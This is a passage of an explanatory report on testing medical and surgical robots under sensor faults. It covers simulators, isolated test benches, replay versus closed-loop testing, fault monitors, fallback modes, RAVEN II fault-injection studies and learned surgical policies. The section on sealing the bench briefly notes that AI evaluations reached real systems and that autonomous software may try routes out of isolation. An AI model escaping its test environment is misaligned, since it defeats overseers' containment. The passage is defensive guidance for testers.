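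NVIDIA's Isaac for Healthcare is a collection of simulation and training tools for medical robots. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that NVIDIA had released an open-source physics framework for it. According to NVIDIA's *Developing Healthcare Robotics with GPU-Native Medical Physics Simulation*, one module simulates a catheter moving through blood vessels under X-ray. The catheter bends and twists, but the vessel walls are rigid, and if the catheter goes through a wall, the software moves it back inside. A sensor fault that would drive a real catheter through an artery wall produces no puncture in the simulation. To detect the danger, the judge would have to measure how far the software moved the catheter back.

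A second NVIDIA module, still in early access, simulates gallbladder removal, including soft tissue, cutting, clipping and burning. It runs at just over 30 frames a second with eight physics calculations per frame, or about 240 calculations a second. The RAVEN II's control loop runs about 1,000 times a second, so at that setting the simulated tissue would update only about once every four control cycles.

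NVIDIA also offers generative simulators, which learn from surgical video and predict the next frames from the robot's movements. The company acknowledges that their output can look realistic without the physical guarantees of a conventional simulator. The output would also be hard to judge, because the simulator generates an image of an artery but stores no position for it that could be compared with the instrument's.

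Older platforms remain in use. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) describes ORBIT-Surgical, which runs on Isaac Sim and simulates tasks such as needle handover and tissue manipulation. Isaac Sim uses the PhysX physics engine, which *CRESSim-MPM* (2025) notes had not achieved realistic cutting and suturing of soft tissue. Sources disagree about SOFA, an open-source framework for modelling tissue. *A Perspective on Open Challenges in Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) calls it efficient even on moderate hardware, while Ou and colleagues consider simulators of its type often too slow for robotics. Both may be right, since a computer that simulates one operation easily may be too slow for the thousands that robot training needs. The physics included in a simulator does not settle whether its virtual patient behaves enough like a real one.

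### What isolation means, and what it costs

A test environment is isolated if it meets four conditions:

- **No patient:** nobody is connected to the device, and nobody's treatment depends on its output.
- **No hospital network:** the bench cannot reach patient records, scanners or other equipment in use.
- **No live data:** engineers may copy recorded scans onto the bench beforehand, but no feed adds to them during a test.
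- **No outbound connection:** nothing on the bench can send data to the outside world.

A "sandbox" does not necessarily meet the four conditions, since a regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement that may involve real patients. Research benches don't always meet them either. Alemzadeh and colleagues' fault injector sent its logs to an online database, which is an outbound connection. An isolated bench would store the logs locally for someone to collect in person after the test.

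Isolation keeps faults away from patients, although a real robot arm on the bench can still hit an engineer. It also makes tests easier to repeat exactly, because outside changes cannot affect them. Tian and colleagues save each test's settings, software versions and random seeds (the numbers that fix a simulation's random choices) so that they can replay it exactly or change only the software's seed. Isolation also protects private data, because diagnostic software cannot send patients' scans outside the test environment.

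The drawback of isolation is that engineers have to model everything they shut out. A busy hospital network may delay a surgeon's commands, but an isolated bench won't reproduce that delay unless someone simulates it. *TeleSim* (2025) does this by placing a simulated network between an operator and a real robot arm. Software updates are another problem, because the hospital may install a newer version than the one tested. Engineers also have to model errors from other devices, such as a records system that supplies the wrong body weight.

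Staff are the hardest part to model. Replayed hand movements continue unchanged when a robot arm jumps, whereas a surgeon might let go or pull back. Alemzadeh and colleagues describe an incident in which a patient lay under anaesthesia for more than an hour while the team tried to fix an unrecoverable system error. A test bench that simulates only the robot would record a safe stop but not the delay.

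### Checking that the bench is sealed

A network diagram or firewall setting shows only how someone intended to isolate the test environment. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that evaluations they believed were isolated had reached real systems. Engineers should therefore test the isolation by trying to break it.

The check starts with the hardware. Someone who didn't build the bench should list every cable, port and wireless card, and remove the wireless cards instead of switching them off in software. If a test uses a real console with a virtual patient, engineers should cut power to the real arms, because a command telling the arms to ignore the console could fail.

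Next, engineers try to contact an outside computer from the bench, using the same permissions as the software under test. They should try web requests, shared drives, time servers and update services. They should test name lookups, which turn a web address into a numerical one, separately because a network that blocks web traffic may still pass lookups on, and a lookup can carry data out. Engineers can easily miss indirect routes, such as a file server that the bench can reach and that has an internet connection when the bench does not.

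A separate monitor should record all traffic at the edge of the test bench, where the software under test cannot alter the log. An empty log could mean no traffic left the bench or the monitor was off, so engineers need to send a harmless test message and confirm that it appears in the log. They can also plant a fake patient record and a fake password on the bench, then watch for either outside it.

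Engineers need to repeat these checks after every change to the bench, because a technician who plugs in a maintenance laptop with a mobile connection can undo the isolation in a minute. They also need to keep monitoring during the tests, because software that chooses its own actions may try a route out that they did not think of.

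## How feedback spreads a sensor fault, and what a safe response is

In a replay test, engineers corrupt sensor data recorded during an earlier run, feed it to the control software, and compare the software's commands with those it gives on clean data. The commands can't change the instrument's recorded path, so they don't affect the next reading. In a closed-loop simulation, such as the test bench described earlier, each command changes the next reading.

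### One instrument and three faults

Suppose an instrument moves in a straight line towards tissue, and its control software runs every 10 ms. If *y* is the sensor reading, each step moves the instrument by

0.1 × (target − *y*)

The instrument starts at 8 mm, its target is 10 mm, and it injures the patient at 13 mm. With a working sensor, the first step is 0.2 mm and each later step is 10% shorter, so the instrument approaches 10 mm without overshooting.

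With a constant sensor bias of 2 mm, the instrument settles in the wrong place, like the biased joint on the test bench. It stops at 8 mm, where the sensor reports 10 mm and the software reports no error. Feedback also holds it there. If something nudges the instrument to 9 mm, the sensor reports 11 mm and the software brings it back to 8 mm.

Next, suppose the reading freezes at 8 mm as the instrument starts moving. At every step, the software calculates that 2 mm remain and orders another 0.2 mm, so the control rule never ends the movement. The instrument passes its target after 10 steps and reaches the injury limit after 25 steps, or 250 ms.

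If every sensor reading arrives 160 ms late, the instrument overshoots to 12.3 mm, swings back past the target, then swings more and more widely until it crosses 13 mm. With a 150 ms delay, the swings slowly die out.

A replay test would use the healthy recording, in which the instrument travels from 8 mm to 10 mm and stops:

| Fault | Error in each command during replay | Result in a closed loop |
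|---|---|---|
| Reading 2 mm too high | 0.2 mm at every step | Settles 2 mm short of the target |
| Reading frozen at 8 mm | Climbs towards 0.2 mm | Reaches the injury limit in 250 ms and keeps going |
| Reading 160 ms late | Peaks at 0.16 mm, then fades | Swings ever more widely |

The bias is the only one of the three faults whose effect stays limited, yet it looks the worst in replay. The recorded instrument never passes 10 mm, so a reading frozen at 8 mm is never more than 2 mm wrong. In the closed loop, the frozen reading is 5 mm wrong by the time the instrument injures the patient. Adding up the command errors doesn't correct the replay test, because after one second the total would put the biased instrument 20 mm off instead of 2 mm.

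### How far replay misleads in practice

Replay is often a reasonable guide to which system is better. Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, simulated a wheeled robot following a figure-of-eight path. The robot estimated its position from imperfect motion sensors and corrected the estimate whenever it detected a known landmark. They compared six position-estimating programs under 24 sensing conditions, including gyroscope bias, noise and complete loss of the landmarks. The program that did best in replay also did best in the closed-loop test in 19 of the 24 conditions. In the other five, choosing the program by replay added at most 3.5 cm to the tracking error.

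Replay was less useful for predicting how badly a program could fail. Under normal sensing, a program that relied on the motion sensors alone had a replay error of 1.5 m, and 26% of its closed-loop runs diverged. Adding a learned correction cut the replay error to about 0.3 m, but 20% of closed-loop runs still diverged. The study tested a simple robot on a flat floor, so these percentages don't apply to surgery.

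Researchers on self-driving cars have compared open-loop and closed-loop tests most often. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published scores for seven systems and found no significant link between how closely they matched a recorded human path and how well they drove in a closed loop. UniAD came closest to the human path but had the second-worst driving score. *LaWanle* (2026) cites earlier tests in which UniAD crashed in 89% of closed-loop runs involving a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. Wang and colleagues found that a newer replay score, based on collisions, staying on the road and progress, predicted closed-loop results much better, although they had only eight systems to compare.

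*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) gives a simple model of why errors multiply. Each mistake takes a robot into situations less like its training data, which raises the chance of another mistake by a fixed amount. If that chance starts at 5% per step and rises by 5 percentage points with each mistake, the robot takes about 71 steps on average to make 19 mistakes, and then makes one at every step. A replay of the same 71 steps would show only three or four mistakes, because the chance would stay at 5%. The model is most relevant to robots trained by imitation, like the one that operated on pig gallbladders, because a frozen image can lead them into positions that no surgeon demonstrated.

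Replay can also penalise a safe robot for differing from the recording, for example by passing to the left of a vessel when the surgeon passed to the right. But closed-loop results depend on the simulator and on details of the controller, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, and the survey recommends using both kinds of test. For a surgical robot, it makes sense to use replay to screen many faults on real recordings, and closed-loop tests to see where the instrument goes.

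### Catching the frozen reading in time

To stop the runaway instrument, engineers can add a monitor that checks the readings separately. Suppose it raises an alarm after 15 identical readings, which takes 150 ms. By then the instrument has moved from 8 mm to 11 mm. If the stop takes another 50 ms and the instrument keeps its speed until then, it halts at 12 mm, 1 mm short of the injury limit.

The time to hazard is how long a fault takes to cause harm if nothing intervenes, here 250 ms. The monitor works only if

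detection time + stopping time < time to hazard

With 15 readings, the left side is 200 ms. A monitor that waits for 25 readings also detects the fault, but by then the instrument is at 13 mm, and it halts at 14 mm. A test that checked only for detection would pass both monitors. In this example, the highest threshold that prevents the injury is 19 readings.

The time to hazard also depends on when the fault begins. If the reading freezes at 4 mm, the software calculates that 6 mm remain and orders 0.6 mm per step. The instrument reaches 13 mm in 150 ms, as the 15-reading alarm sounds, and halts at 16 mm. In general, this instrument halts at 20 − *f* millimetres, where *f* is the position at which the reading froze. The monitor therefore prevents injury only when *f* is above 7 mm, and a single successful test at 8 mm would not reveal the failures at lower positions.

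This monitor would also sound an alarm 150 ms into every pause, because an instrument at rest gives identical readings too. To avoid this, the monitor has to compare the readings with the commanded motion. For example, it could raise an alarm once the software has commanded 1 mm of movement and the reading hasn't changed. An instrument at rest would then cause no alarm. After a freeze at 8 mm, the alarm would sound in 50 ms and the instrument would halt at 10 mm. After a freeze at 4 mm, it would halt at 8.2 mm.

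Even this version cannot distinguish a frozen sensor from a jammed motor, the same problem as with the kinked insulin tube. If a reading freezes during a pause, it also cannot detect the fault until the instrument moves again.

Each false alarm may stop an operation. A monitor that checks 100 readings a second makes 720,000 checks in a two-hour operation. If one healthy check in 100,000 triggers an alarm, and every alarm stops the robot, it stops about seven times. Loosening the alarm limit reduces false alarms but misses more faults. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh, 2019) reports a small experiment on the RAVEN II in which a tight limit caught all ten failures caused by sudden jumps but raised seven false alarms, while a looser limit missed all ten failures.

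### Ways of detecting a fault

Redundancy means measuring the same thing with more than one sensor. ROBODOC, a bone-milling robot, has two encoders at each joint. According to *ROBODOC® System* (Jung, 2016), its software checks that they agree within a tolerance and can switch off the arm if they don't. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, so some systems use three and go with the majority.

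Sensors that share a part can still fail together, like the two on a bent mounting. In *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a force sensor for catheter-sized instruments. The sensor has eight measuring points on four optical fibres, so one broken fibre disables two points at once.

Plausibility checks compare a reading with what is physically possible or expected. For example, a joint angle must be wrong if it is outside the joint's range or changes faster than the motor can turn. While ROBODOC is cutting, its software checks that the tip stays within a planned volume, with a 3 mm margin. The software calculates this volume from the shape of the implant rather than from the file of cutting paths, so an error in that file does not corrupt the check. Plausibility checks are poor at catching faults that produce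 believable readings. A 2 mm bias would fit inside a 3 mm margin, and a reading frozen at 8 mm is always within range.

Model-based estimation predicts what a sensor should report from recent commands and other sensors, and raises an alarm if the difference between the prediction and the reading (the residual) grows too large. The comparison with commanded motion is a simple version. But a model that restarts from the latest reading at every step can miss slow drift. At 100 steps per second, a drift of 0.01 mm per step puts the reading off by 1 mm after one second, although no single step looks unusual.

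A model can also replace missing data. Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the force at an instrument's tip from whichever measuring points still worked. Its typical error was 0.0066 newtons with all eight working and 0.0126 with four missing, while networks trained only on complete data were off by more than 0.12. But the network received a list of the failed points. When they also added a small bias not on the list, the error with four points missing rose to 0.0313 newtons. They tested the network on recorded forces, so the results don't show how hard a robot would press if it relied on these estimates.

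Retraining a model to handle one fault can worsen its results in other tests. Raghavan and Singh retrained some of their position estimators on longer losses of landmark data. One estimator's tracking error under several simultaneous faults fell from 1.72 m to 1.06 m. Another estimator also improved in that test, but its error at the longest outage more than doubled when landmark loss was the only fault. Engineers who retrain a model to fix one failed test should therefore repeat the tests it already passed.

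Some slow faults may need a person to recognise them. Hourtash gives an example involving gravity compensation, the motor effort that holds up the arm's weight. The compensation goes out of calibration over several seconds or longer, and he notes that handling this often takes human judgement.

### When stopping does harm

After detecting a fault, a device enters a fallback mode, which often means stopping. For fast faults, Hourtash describes a safe state in which a relay cuts power to all the robot's motors. The motors are wired so that their own rotation slows them, and brakes stop the arm within a set distance. ROBODOC responds in two stages, depending on the force on the cutter. At 1.5 kilograms-force (about 15 newtons), the robot stops moving and turns off the cutter. At twice that force, the system cuts power to both the robot and the cutter.

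Stopping works well when a robot is milling bone, because a stationary cutter does little further damage, but less well when a needle is halfway through the wall of a blood vessel. Heartbeat and breathing keep the vessel moving, so a rigidly held needle may tear it. Withdrawing the needle might prevent the tear, but the robot would need the needle's position, which the sensor fault may have made uncertain. Withdrawal also leaves a hole that someone has to close. It might be safer for the arm to give way to small forces while it alerts the surgeon. A simulation with a motionless vessel would make the rigid stop look harmless.

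If a sensor fails while a robot is clamping a bleeding artery, the arm should stop but the jaws should keep gripping. If only motor force holds the jaws closed, cutting power to every motor would release the artery, so engineers may need a different fallback for the jaws than for the arm.

Jaws that lock shut cause a problem when the surgeon needs to remove the instrument. FDA recommends that a fallback mode not get in the way of a person taking over treatment. The operating team also has to prepare. AORN's *When the Robot Malfunctions* advises keeping the key for the robot arm within easy reach.

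Some infusions must not stop. Certain drugs that support blood pressure wear off within minutes, so switching off the pump could cause a dangerous fall in pressure. As an alternative, the FDA's guidance describes a pump that alerts the user and continues at a preset rate without feedback if the sensor becomes disconnected. However, Simalatsar (2023), in *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials*, considers delivery without feedback a good fit for low-risk treatments with a wide safe range, such as vitamin C or paracetamol. The blood-pressure drugs have a much narrower range, so a fixed rate can keep the patient safe only until someone takes over.

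Suppose a pressure sensor drifts downwards for ten minutes before the monitor detects it. Meanwhile, the controller increases the dose to correct a fall in pressure that never happened. If the pump then continues at its latest rate, the overdose continues. A rate from before the drift would probably be safer, but the device has to store it and estimate when the drift began.

A fallback that is safe at first may not stay safe. If a patient can tolerate a fixed infusion rate for two minutes and a nurse needs three minutes to respond, the fallback fails even if the pump works as designed. Testers therefore need to continue the simulation after the device stops or changes mode, until a simulated person could realistically have taken over.

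### Alarms and recovery

An alarm has to give the user enough information to act. FDA recommends that the device show that it has entered a fallback mode, why it did so and what it is doing now, including details such as how much drug it has delivered. A test should check that the alarm sounds early enough and identifies the right problem. If a loose sensor sets off a low blood pressure alarm, a nurse could increase the dose in response.

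Feedback can also hide a problem from other alarms. If a patient's lungs are getting worse, an automatic oxygen device may keep blood oxygen normal by supplying more and more oxygen. A monitor that measures only blood oxygen will not sound an alarm until the device reaches its limit. The FDA therefore recommends displaying how much treatment the device is delivering and has delivered, with an alarm if necessary.

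Recovery needs its own tests, because sensor faults often come and go. In the frozen-reading example, the instrument halts at 12 mm. If the sensor starts working again and the software resumes control without the surgeon's confirmation, the instrument moves back towards 10 mm, perhaps while the surgeon is freeing it by hand. Similarly, if a nurse gives a dose while a drug pump's sensor is out, the controller has no record of that dose and may deliver too much when it resumes. FDA recommends that, before automatic control resumes, the device prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave. Testers should end some faults partway through a run and check what the device does next.

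### How the pass criterion changes the verdict

Consider again the run in which the reading freezes at 8 mm, the alarm sounds after 15 identical readings and the instrument halts at 12 mm. Whether it passes depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The monitor detects the fault | Pass |
| The instrument stays short of 13 mm | Pass |
| It halts at least 100 ms before it would have caused injury | Fail, with 50 ms to spare |
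| It stays within 1 mm of its target | Fail, because it ends 2 mm beyond |
| It completes the movement | Fail |
| The same run without the fault causes no alarm | Fail, because the alarm sounds once the instrument comes to rest |

The biased instrument passes a test that requires its final reading to match the target, but fails one that requires its true position to be within 1 mm of the target.

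A driving system's score can depend on how the rules treat slow driving. Wang and colleagues report that the driving system Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under rules that penalised slow driving and 73.86 under rules that reported speed separately and relaxed the time limit. Another system, SafeDrive, had the best safety results of eight systems on recorded data but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which led to penalties for slow driving and timeouts.

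Testers should set separate limits for injury, detection time, fallback, alarm, recovery and false alarms, and require a surgical robot to meet all of them. Averaging caution and progress into one score would be a mistake, since finishing quickly doesn't make up for cutting an artery. Testers should set the limits before the first run and base them on the anatomy involved, because a halt at 12 mm is safe if the artery lies at 13 mm but not if it lies at 11.5 mm.

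A pass or fail also doesn't show how close the result was. The 15-reading monitor leaves a margin of 1 mm and a 19-reading monitor leaves only 0.2 mm, but both pass the injury criterion. With the 19-reading monitor, a slightly slower brake would result in an injury. FDA recommends that manufacturers show graphs of the device's response over time, which would let a reviewer see the difference.

A robot that stops at the slightest irregularity can also pass too easily, because it will do well on most injury criteria, especially if the simulated patient is not harmed while the robot is stopped. Testers should therefore include normal operations with no injected fault, and count unnecessary stops and unfinished tasks.

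## Fault-injection experiments on surgical robots

Researchers usually need access to a surgical robot's control software to inject faults into it. The RAVEN II's software is open source, and from 2015 to 2020 researchers used it in a series of experiments where the robot carried out human movements with deliberate errors added. Newer research robots choose their own movements from camera images, and the main results for these robots are task completion rates with working cameras.

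### The 2015 campaign on the RAVEN II

Alemzadeh and colleagues used STPA to trace dangerous commands back to possible causes in the control loop. From this, they drew up 45 scenarios and chose 25 places in the control software to inject faults. In 2,146 runs, the physical robot repeated a recorded surgical movement while the injector changed values in the program.

Most of the runs revealed little. In some, the false value was within the normal range and had no visible effect. In others, the robot hung or made an emergency stop before the log was complete. The paper doesn't count these outcomes separately, so the campaign can't show how often a fault becomes a hazard.

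The team learned more from a set of scenarios with visible effects, which they repeated for a total of 368 injections and recorded by hand. The result often depended on whether the robot was starting up, when each arm moves from its resting position into the surgical field, or already working:

| Faulty value | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motor position, stuck or intermittent | 10 | The software detected a problem and made an emergency stop |
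| Motor speed, stuck | 5 | Unintended rotation and an emergency stop during start-up, no effect afterwards |
| Motor speed, intermittently zero | 5 | An instrument hit the floor of the workspace during start-up, no effect afterwards |
| Status of the safety processor, intermittently wrong | 10 | The robot repeated its start-up over and over; once working, it stopped or its brakes went on and off |
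| Motor current in the software, stuck | 1 | Both arms jumped and cables broke on both |
| Motor current in outgoing data packets, stuck | 5 | No effect during start-up; afterwards the arms jumped and cables broke |

The fault in the first row most resembles a faulty encoder, and the robot handled it safely. However, the software checked motor current rather than position. If a false position reading is far from the target, the controller commands a large correction, and the requested current exceeds a limit. The software then stops sending a regular signal to a separate safety processor, which applies the brakes. An encoder that drifts slowly would cause only small corrections, so this check would probably miss it.

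The speed faults had no effect after start-up, so a test that skipped start-up would have missed the collision. The campaign also showed that the collision could happen because nothing monitored the robot during start-up. Nothing monitored the circuit boards that carried data between the software and the motors either, and the safety processor received no feedback from the motors or brakes. The robot's original specification had required that feedback, but the builders left it out, and fault injection is good at finding such gaps between a design and the finished machine.

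Physical tests give the least data on the faults that would hurt a patient most, because those faults can also damage the robot. To avoid such damage, Alemzadeh and colleagues repeated the most violent faults only a few times. They injected a stuck motor current through the software only once. Whenever a cable broke, the repair put the robot out of use for almost an hour.

### Recreating failures from incident reports

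In the same year, Alemzadeh and colleagues used their RAVEN II simulator to recreate failures from FDA incident reports. In one report from 2013, the readings from two sensors on a da Vinci joint, an encoder and a potentiometer, did not match or were out of range. The robot stopped with an error that came back after an emergency power-off and restart. The surgical team abandoned the operation, although the patient was already under anaesthesia and had an incision for the instruments.

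To imitate an encoder failure, the researchers corrupted the packets that carry encoder readings to the control software. For 61 of 64 such faults on the physical RAVEN II, the safety processor stopped the robot and only a complete restart of the software and hardware cleared the error, as intended. Across all types of fault, 96 of 110 had the intended effect. Because the researchers picked faults that they expected to cause trouble, these figures measure how reliably the injector reproduces a known failure rather than how safe the robot is.

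The experiment also reproduced the outcome of the da Vinci incident, but not its cause. The injected faults included a wrong number of circuit boards and a wrong board address, which software can recognise as invalid. An encoder that reads 2° too high sends a normal packet containing a plausible value. The 61 stops show that the RAVEN II reacts to garbled communication, but they provide little evidence of how it handles a sensor that sends plausible but wrong readings.

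It is also unclear how well the simulator predicted the robot's behaviour. The researchers injected 5,500 faults in simulation but tabulated outcomes only for the 110 on the physical robot.

### Monitors that follow the steps of an operation

The RAVEN II's software applies the same current limit throughout an operation. But a gripper should open wide to release tissue, while opening that wide when carrying tissue is a fault. A context-aware monitor identifies which step the robot is on and applies limits for that step.

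Yasar and colleagues built such a monitor in 2019 for a physical RAVEN II. Five people who had never used the console practised for 30 minutes and then recorded ten fault-free runs, in which the robot moved blocks that stood in for dead tissue. For each step of the task, the monitor learned the highest and lowest positions and gripper angles in those runs. The researchers then replayed recorded movements with false positions or gripper angles and used a separate camera to check whether the robot had failed.

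For sudden jumps, the results depended on the choice of limit, as discussed earlier under false alarms. Gripper faults were easier to detect. In 16 runs with a false gripper angle, the robot dropped the block six times, and the monitor caught all six with either a tight or a loose limit. The tight limit caused two false alarms and the loose one caused one.

With the tight limit, the monitor's alarm came an average of 14.4 seconds before the block was dropped, compared with 11.4 seconds with the loose limit. The average warning before failures from sudden jumps was 1.7 seconds. That is long enough for an automatic stop, but it may not be long enough for a surgeon to notice the alarm, understand it and react. The 1.7-second average also comes from only ten failures and could hide cases with almost no warning.

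In *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020) replaced the learned limits with neural networks. One network recognises the current gesture, such as reaching for a needle. A second network, trained only for that gesture, then checks whether the movement is going wrong.

In one study, researchers injected 651 faults into a simulated RAVEN II as it picked up a block and dropped it into a container, and 498 of them caused a failure. The timing of a fault mattered as much as its size. Among faults that held the gripper fairly closed, at 0.3 to 0.8 radians, 2 of the 72 shorter ones made the robot drop the block early. The longer ones, which may have lasted past the moment of release, left the block stuck in the gripper in 94 of 96 runs. At wider angles, the robot usually dropped the block however long the fault lasted.

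For the monitor, Yasar and Alemzadeh used 115 simulated demonstrations, some with faults and some without. They also tested it on 39 recordings of suturing from a physical da Vinci research robot. Those recordings contained human mistakes, such as moving the needle out of view, but no injected faults.

| | Block transfer with simulated faults | Suturing with human mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score with gesture recognition | 0.88 | 0.76 |
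| F1 score without it | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Average time of alarm with gesture recognition | 1,693 ms after the error | 57 ms after the error |
| Average time of alarm without it | 457 ms after the error | 221 ms before the error |
| Errors caught in advance with gesture recognition | 28% | 44% |

The F1 score combines precision (*P*), the share of alarms that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of errors that the monitor catches:

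F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

A score of 0.88 could mean that the monitor catches 88% of errors and that 88% of its alarms are correct. It could also mean that the monitor catches every error but 21% of its alarms are false, or that every alarm is correct but the monitor misses 21% of errors, which would be much worse in an operation. The more detailed results for block transfer are worse. When Yasar and Alemzadeh gave the second stage the current gesture, it flagged 62% of the unsafe data samples and wrongly flagged 13% of the safe ones.

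Recognising the gesture made the alarms more accurate but later, because the monitor has to identify the gesture before it can assess it. The 1,693 ms that the paper's summary calls a "reaction time window" is the average delay. The 2019 monitor gave 1.7 seconds of warning before a jump failure, while the 2020 monitor was on average 1.7 seconds late, so the sign matters when comparing the two numbers. In the earlier example of a frozen reading, the instrument reached the injury limit in 250 ms, so even an alarm 457 ms late would be useless.

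The reported delay may be longer than the real one, because the researchers labelled a whole suturing gesture as faulty even if the mistake came near its end. Individual delays also varied, with a standard deviation of 5.7 seconds for block transfer.

The size of the position faults is also uncertain. Both papers give values up to 65,000 mm, or 65 metres, which is implausible for a robot that stands beside an operating table. The intended unit is probably micrometres, which would make the largest fault 65 mm. In that case, about half of the position faults in the 2020 experiment would be between 3 and 6 mm, and the rest would be between 6 and 65 mm. The smaller faults would be a little below the 7 mm error that a biased encoder caused on the earlier test bench.

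### Why a false command is not a false reading

The researchers tested both monitors by injecting faults into the movement commands they sent to the robot. The robot went to the wrong place or opened its gripper too far, and the monitors used accurate sensor readings of these movements to detect the problem.

Suppose a gripper should hold a block at 0.6 radians. In the 2020 experiment, the injector would change the command to 1.2 radians. The gripper would open and drop the block, and the monitor would receive a reading of 1.2 and could raise an alarm. If instead the command were correct but the angle sensor read 0.6 radians too low, the controller would open the gripper to 1.2 radians to make the sensor report 0.6. The block would still fall, but the monitor would receive the 0.6 reading expected when the gripper is holding the block.

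The detection rates therefore don't apply to sensor faults. A monitor that relies on the robot's position data may detect a bad command, a careless surgeon or an intruder on the network, and still miss a biased encoder completely. To detect the bias, it would need a source of information that doesn't share the fault. Both experiments had such a source, a camera that recorded whether the block fell, but the researchers used it only to check the monitor's results. They deliberately kept it out of the monitor, partly because blood or an instrument can block a camera's view during surgery.

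Software can simulate a sensor fault realistically, because a control program processes a wrong number the same way whether it comes from a damaged encoder or from test code. But the test's realism depends on where the wrong number enters the program. If the injector changes a reading as it arrives, every part of the program receives the false value, including the safety checks. If it changes a variable further along, a safety check may still receive the true value and catch a fault that it would miss if the sensor really failed.

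### Robots that choose their own movements

In robotics, a policy is the software that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. A learned policy is trained on examples, so it has no written rules that an engineer could inspect for a missing check.

SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins system that operated on pig gallbladders, has two learned parts. A planner uses the most recent endoscope images to select an instruction in words, which can be the next task or a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. A second program turns the instruction into movements, using the endoscope and small cameras on the instruments' wrists. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system succeeded on all eight gallbladders without human help. According to ZME Science, each procedure had 17 steps, and the robot corrected itself about six times in each.

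Without those corrections, a sequence of 17 steps that each succeed 99% of the time would succeed only 84% of the time. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), people taught the robot to recover by deliberately putting it into bad positions, for example by missing a grasp, and then demonstrating how to continue. This resembles fault injection, except that the error was in the robot's position while its cameras worked correctly.

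Recovery depends on those cameras. If the endoscope image freezes just before a grasp, the planner keeps receiving an image of open jaws beside the gallbladder, whatever the jaws are doing. It might order the same grasp again or correct an error that no longer exists. The wrist cameras might prevent a wrong movement, but the planner doesn't use them. The six corrections per procedure are good evidence that SRT-H can handle its own movement errors, but they don't show how it would handle a false image.

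The project page also shows the robot working on tissue with red dye, which imitated blood and did not appear in its training. A systematic review, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, reports that some policies cope well with blood after training in simulations with randomly varied conditions. These results are useful, but the camera in the dye test correctly showed an unusual scene, whereas blood on the lens would hide part of the scene.

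Kim and colleagues came closer to testing a lost sensor when they evaluated a version of SRT-H that had no wrist cameras. It succeeded in 7 of 9 attempts on the real robot across three tasks: placing the first clip, placing the third clip and cutting the duct. Nine attempts are too few to measure precisely how much performance drops without the cameras. The comparison is also between two designs, and a robot that has always worked without wrist cameras may behave quite differently from one that loses them halfway through a cut.

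The perfect score leaves some doubt about the robot's reliability. A robot that fails on 31% of gallbladders would have about a 5% chance of succeeding on eight in a row. The eight tests also used organs outside the body, so the robot didn't have to cope with breathing or bleeding.

Other learned systems assist a surgeon who stays in charge. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the camera throughout complete soft-tissue operations in living bodies. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) compared several policies on suture following, in which the robot manages the thread while the surgeon sews, and concluded that such help is feasible. The surgeon is looking at the same tissue and may notice a fault, but a bad endoscope image reaches both the surgeon and the system that moves the endoscope.

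### Scoring policies in generated video

Testing a policy on real tissue is slow because someone has to reset the robot, and often replace the organ, after each attempt. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) tried to replace many of these attempts with generated video. Their generative simulator is of a kind that NVIDIA offers, and several of the researchers work there.

The simulator starts from a real endoscope image. The policy selects its next movements based on this image, and the simulator generates 12 video frames showing what those movements would do. The process then repeats from the last frame. People or a second AI model then watch the full video and judge whether the robot completed its task.

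To check the simulator, the researchers took three policies at two stages of training and gave them four tasks on a practice pad: picking up a needle, handing it over, pushing it through and tying a knot. Each policy attempted each task ten times on a physical da Vinci research robot. The researchers then repeated the attempts in the simulator, starting from the same images.

Success rates in the simulator had a correlation of 0.72 with those on the real robot when people judged the videos, and 0.76 when the AI model did. Squaring these figures shows that the simulated rates account for a little over half of the variation in the real ones. Some of the rest is chance, because ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a policy's true success rate. The correlation also varied by task, and when people judged, it was 0.84 for tying knots but only 0.47 for handing over the needle.

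The simulator overestimated success rates by an average of 14 percentage points with human judges and 15 points with the AI judge. In some videos, a needle jumped into a gripper that had missed it. When the researchers trained the simulator only on successful attempts and attempts with a recovery, without any failures, the overestimate rose to about 33 points.

Zbinden and colleagues also simulated the version of SRT-H without wrist cameras. It succeeded in 8 of 9 simulated attempts and 7 of 9 attempts on the real robot. These totals are close, but a simulator that always showed success would have scored 9 of 9, which is nearly as close to the real result.

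These results support using the simulator to choose which policies to try on a real robot, but give much less support for using it to test sensor faults, because the study ran the policies on clean images. A policy that receives a false image may make movements that appear nowhere in the training data, and the simulator would have to extrapolate their effects on tissue. The researchers tested the simulator on some unusual movements, but judged the resulting videos only by eye. The simulator can't yet be used to test encoder faults, because it produces only images and the policies in the study didn't use joint readings.

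A tester could simulate a camera fault by freezing or blurring the last generated frame, but only in the copy given to the policy. The simulator generates the next frame from the same image, so if it also used the altered copy, the fault would become part of the simulated patient.

The effect of smoke also depends on when it appears. On the real robot, each policy carried out 20 movements before processing a new image. If it moved at the rate of its training data, 15 or 30 movements per second, it processed a new image every 0.7 to 1.3 seconds. In the simulator, it carried out 12 movements at 10 per second, so the interval was 1.2 seconds. A single smoky image could therefore misdirect the robot for about a second, while smoke that appeared and cleared between images would have no effect. Because the intervals differ, the same half-second of smoke could affect the simulated robot but not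 the real one.

### The Johns Hopkins operating-room replica

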